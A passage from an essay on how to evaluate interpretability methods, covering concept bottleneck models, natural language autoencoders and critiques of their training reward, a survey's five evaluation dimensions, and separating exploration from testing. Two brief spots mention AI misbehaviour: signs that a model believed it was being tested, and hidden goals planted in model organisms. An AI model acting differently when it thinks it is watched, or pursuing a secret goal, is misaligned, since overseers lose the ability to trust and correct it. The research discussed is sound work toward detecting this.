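| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts chosen by experts, such as signs of arthritis in an X-ray, and then bases its answer on those predictions. None of the four families meets all three standards. The table gives no scoring rule, so readers can't easily tell what evidence would turn a "maybe" into a "yes". The "no" for autoencoders' reproducibility also seems too harsh, since about half of the features in Gerasimov and colleagues' experiment reappeared in nearly every run.

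Lee and colleagues' example is more persuasive than the table. It involves a hypothetical translation model trained on text in which every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. A neuron that makes the model choose the masculine "el doctor" might represent doctors or men. Both interpretations would pass any number of tests on similar text, because they make different predictions only for a female doctor or a man with another job. To tell them apart, a researcher has to test the model on those cases.

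### Fluent descriptions of activations

A newer method produces explanations that are especially easy to believe. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced it at Anthropic in May, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One copy of a language model turns an activation into a short English description, and another turns the description back into an activation. Training rewards the pair for reconstructing the original activation closely, so nobody has to supply correct descriptions.

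Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argued in October that this reward doesn't measure whether a description is true. They imagine a description with two claims: that an activation occurs on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to rebuild the activation. The second could be false, and the score would fall only if its wording moved the rebuilt activation further from the original.

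They want a check that could refute the description, and give an example from earlier research at Anthropic. Researchers thought a model worked out the capital of the state containing Dallas by first representing Texas. When they replaced the Texas feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". If they had been wrong about the feature, the answer would probably not have changed that way.

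Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran checks of this kind. In one, a description suggested that Claude was planning to end a line of verse with "rabbit". They changed the word to "mouse", rebuilt activations from both versions of the description, and used the difference to steer the model, which then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. But some claims are much harder to check. Their descriptions also suggested that a model believed it was being tested, and these signs weakened when the prompts became more realistic. Šekrst and Geld point out that the signs would also have weakened if the activation had tracked only how artificial a prompt looked.

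Their argument concerns what the score can guarantee. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* offers some evidence on how often the descriptions are wrong. When the method began with plausible descriptions, training reduced their plausibility from 21% to 7.6%. When it began with implausible ones, training raised plausibility only from 0.08% to 0.7%. The post counts a description as implausible if, for example, it mentions dogs when the text is a recipe. It avoids the word "false" because an odd description might still be true of the computation. It is unclear whether the result would hold at a larger scale.

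### Keeping people in the evaluation

None of these tests shows that an explanation helps anyone. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November, recommend evaluating methods on five dimensions:

1. Attribution faithfulness: whether the importance scores match what happens when researchers change the parts in question.
2. Completeness: how much of the behaviour those parts account for.
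3. Stability: whether the findings survive new random starts, settings and paraphrases.
4. Causal validity: whether the parts are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour.
5. Human interpretability: whether people can understand and use the explanation.

For the last dimension, they suggest forward simulation with a comparison group. If people predict 60% of a model's outputs without an explanation and 72% with one, the explanation's utility is 0.12. They also suggest measuring whether explanations help people fix errors and whether different people interpret an explanation the same way. Agreement is the weakest of these measures because people can agree on a wrong interpretation. Yet for sparse autoencoders, the survey's guidance on human interpretability prioritizes whether people and models describe a feature consistently.

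The dimensions can also conflict. In the toy model with two copies of the input, removing either A or B alone changes nothing, so each is sufficient but not necessary. Barez and colleagues say that circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once. They present the framework as a starting point, and acknowledge that its thresholds are somewhat arbitrary and that testing all five dimensions may require too many resources for large studies.

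### Room for exploration

Requirements like these could discourage the open-ended exploration that Olah and Jermyn defended. A researcher who had to define the question, the permitted forms and the error measure in advance might miss something unexpected.

The people who propose the stricter standards mostly agree that exploratory work need not meet them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts such work, Leavitt and Morcos call intuition an "indispensable first step", and Šekrst and Geld accept a looser standard when a description only suggests where to look next. Natural language autoencoders have already been useful in this way. Their descriptions suggested that early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 were treating an English-speaking user as Russian, so the researchers searched the training data and found translated prompts paired with untranslated responses. The reliability of the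 descriptions hardly mattered, because the researchers could check the faulty data directly.

The difficulty is keeping exploration separate from testing. A pattern that someone noticed in a set of examples will look strong in those same examples. As a simple safeguard, Bennett and colleagues describe using a loose threshold to pick a brain region in one half of the data and then testing that region in the other half. Interpretability researchers can similarly test a pattern on new inputs or a retrained model.

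That works only when a second test exists. Šekrst and Geld note that researchers can verify a hidden goal in a model organism because they planted it, but they can't check a model in ordinary use this way. A description that attributes a secret goal to such a model may be a good reason to investigate, but it remains a hypothesis until someone finds a test it could fail.
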